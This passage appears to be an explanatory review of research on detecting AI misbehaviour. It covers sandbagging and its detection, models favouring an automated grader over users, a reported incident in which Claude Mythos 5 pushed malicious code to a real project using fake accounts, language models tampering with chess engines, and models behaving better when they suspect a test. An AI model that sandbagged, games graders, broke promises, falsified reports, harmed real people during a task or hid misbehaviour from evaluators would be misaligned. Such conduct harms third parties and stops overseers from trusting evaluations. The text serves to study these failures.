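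The probes did better than behavioural methods. They correctly detected one sandbagger's deception on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them. The investigators struggled to decide how much to trust the probes when other evidence contradicted them.

In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. Showing a sandbagger a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

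An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need proof that it was holding back. They can train the model on a few correct answers and then measure its ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term precaution, but warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities a model conceals for its own reasons.

The method also needs correct answers to questions of the same kind, because training on other tasks did not work. The investigators in the game got these answers from a stronger model. If an agent were more capable than any other available system, the overseer would need another source. The game also used few models and only one team of investigators, so it can't provide reliable error rates for any of the methods.

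### Raising a score by adding noise

Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for withheld ability by making small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and then testing it again. Damaging a model should not improve its score, so a rise suggests that it was withholding ability. A plausible explanation is that giving a wrong answer on purpose takes extra processing, which this noise may disrupt before it harms the underlying ability.

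Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, or "sandbag", and tested them at about 100 noise levels, with five random draws of noise at each. In most individual trials, the sandbagging model's score rose by more than its largest rise when it was not sandbagging. The share of such trials ranged from 61% for a small Llama model to 100% for a version of Mistral.

Noise also restored the scores of models that needed a password to perform well. When these models had the password and were already doing their best, noise never improved their scores. This is encouraging evidence about false positives, because it compares the same models when they were underperforming and when they were not.

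A real overseer would have a harder job. The researchers could run each model honestly to learn how much its score might rise by luck, but an overseer doesn't have an honest copy of a suspect model. No single amount of noise worked for every model and test, so the overseer would also have to try many amounts. With 500 trials, some scores are likely to rise by chance, which is the look-elsewhere effect again.

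Taylor and colleagues tried a related method, called fuzzing, after their game had ended. They thought it showed promise but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the result. This test was also easier than the one the investigators had faced, because the team already knew which models were sandbagging.

### Changing one belief

An agent can reveal its aim by how it acts when its beliefs change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. A model might learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what its developers want. A model with either aim would behave the same way as long as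 the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One set stated that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code, while users preferred double ones. The other set reversed the two preferences. The measure is then:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

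A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents had to describe both preferences. If they mentioned only the grader's, a model optimizing to please users might treat that preference as theirs too.

The researchers used training instead of a prompt because models often recognised a stated conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, identified one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

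The researchers first tested the method on three models they had each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, perhaps because its training had been the least successful. The researchers also tested models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one type of model, and from 2 to 15 for another.

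They then tested versions of o3 from different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
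|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. The same change would have lowered these odds for a model that followed OpenAI's leadership. The late version also showed a much larger gap in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

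The researchers detected this tendency from behaviour alone, but they had to retrain the model and guess in advance which parties it might be serving. A gap of zero would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have no preference for the grader or might not have used its new beliefs during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. They also worry that more capable models might detect implanted beliefs.

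### When new facts did not change the behaviour

A false belief was a possible excuse for an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, AISI gave the model internet access for an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

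Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by returning the model to the moment just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the results of its later actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

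After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The last result helps explain the others. The model stopped in most replays where the summary contained a prohibition, so it was using the summary when deciding what to do. The facts about the maintainer were in the same summary but had no visible effect on its actions. The model's answers to questions were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour during the task.

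The simplest explanation is that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task and gave too little weight to the harm. Its behaviour does not establish that it had a secret aim of harming the maintainer. Its training may also have taught it to recognise harm better when answering questions than when working on a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this possible but could not test it without details of the training.

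The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants.

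Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also more often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains why newer models behaved better.

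### Language models that cheated at chess

AI models also cheated at chess in an experiment by Palisade Research. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win as Black against Stockfish, which none of them could do by ordinary play. Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a news report for Chess.com, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game without any suggestion that they should. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports the same of OpenAI's o3.

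The models ran a second copy of Stockfish for their own use, replaced the opposing engine, or overwrote the stored position. The opposing engine, which played White, would resign if its evaluation put it 500 centipawns behind, so a model could win by making White's position look bad enough.

Regan's test could not have detected most of this, because it judges players by the quality of their moves. Taking moves from a second copy of Stockfish would raise a player's match rate, but replacing the opponent or the position wins the game without any good moves. In one position that the models inserted, Black had a queen and White had only a king. Klein points out that White's king could capture the queen, leaving a draw.

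The researchers knew about the tampering because they could see the models' commands and the altered files. Pieces had also vanished from the board in ways no legal move could explain. This evidence is more like the phones and text messages in human cases than a z-score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o almost never cheated at first, but according to Klein they cheated more than two-thirds of the time after reading that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". The same models could therefore look honest or dishonest depending on a few words in the prompt.

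People disagree about whether this counts as cheating. David Joerg of Chess.com argued that AI is "just extremely literal" and that users should state the rules they want it to follow. The Palisade researchers replied to a similar objection that they want AI systems to be trustworthy. The Mythos 5 replays give each side some support, since an explicit prohibition stopped most but not all of the attacks.

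The problem persists in models newer than those in the chess experiment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the leading AI companies sometimes satisfy the literal terms of a task in ways its designers did not intend. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning made this substantially more common, as did letting them reason for longer.

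### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model's behaviour in a test is evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a more specific measure, for which Anthropic used the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Anthropic found such an influence in 43% of the conversations in its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't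 show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A simple experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour".

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
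|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, Fable 5.2 appears to cheat 46 percentage points less often than its predecessor, but the difference is only 23 points without it. An evaluator using an obvious test would therefore see twice as much improvement as one using a less obvious test.

peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, without changing whether the model thought it was in a test. But a warning in the same post supports the general concern. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most tasks in a larger set that its record looked almost unbelievably honest. On closer inspection, some runs that had looked like errors by the grader turned out to be cases where the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

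An agent's good record in tests is hard to use as a reliable baseline if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 30% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and in none when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will take shortcuts in only 1.2% of them. An overseer who treated 1.2% as the agent's normal rate would greatly underestimate how often it takes shortcuts in real work.

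Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that its targets were simulated, but they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use, and therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

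Researchers have responded partly by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in a widely used alternative. The institute also fed the simulation summaries of real coding tasks from its own staff, which let it check whether models were reacting to the task itself or to other signs of a simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods, including measurements of how well models can tell tests from real use.

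As models improve, simulations may not be realistic enough to test them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Excluding it was better than misreading its behaviour, but this leaves the overseer without evidence about one of the most capable systems.

Another response is to look for suspicion that the model does not express. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between the two.

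Reading only what models write is likely to become less useful. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much unseen could also consider whether it is being tested and write nothing about it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

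An overseer could detect a model that behaves better when it suspects a test by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour on matching tasks in real use. Good behaviour in the tests would make worse behaviour elsewhere easier to notice. The league manager in the Metta case made a similar comparison between online and over-the-board games. But the overseer would have to find real tasks that closely match the tests and recognise bad behaviour in the records of real work. The 34% and 7% for Fable 5.2 are easy to compare because only one line of the prompt changed.
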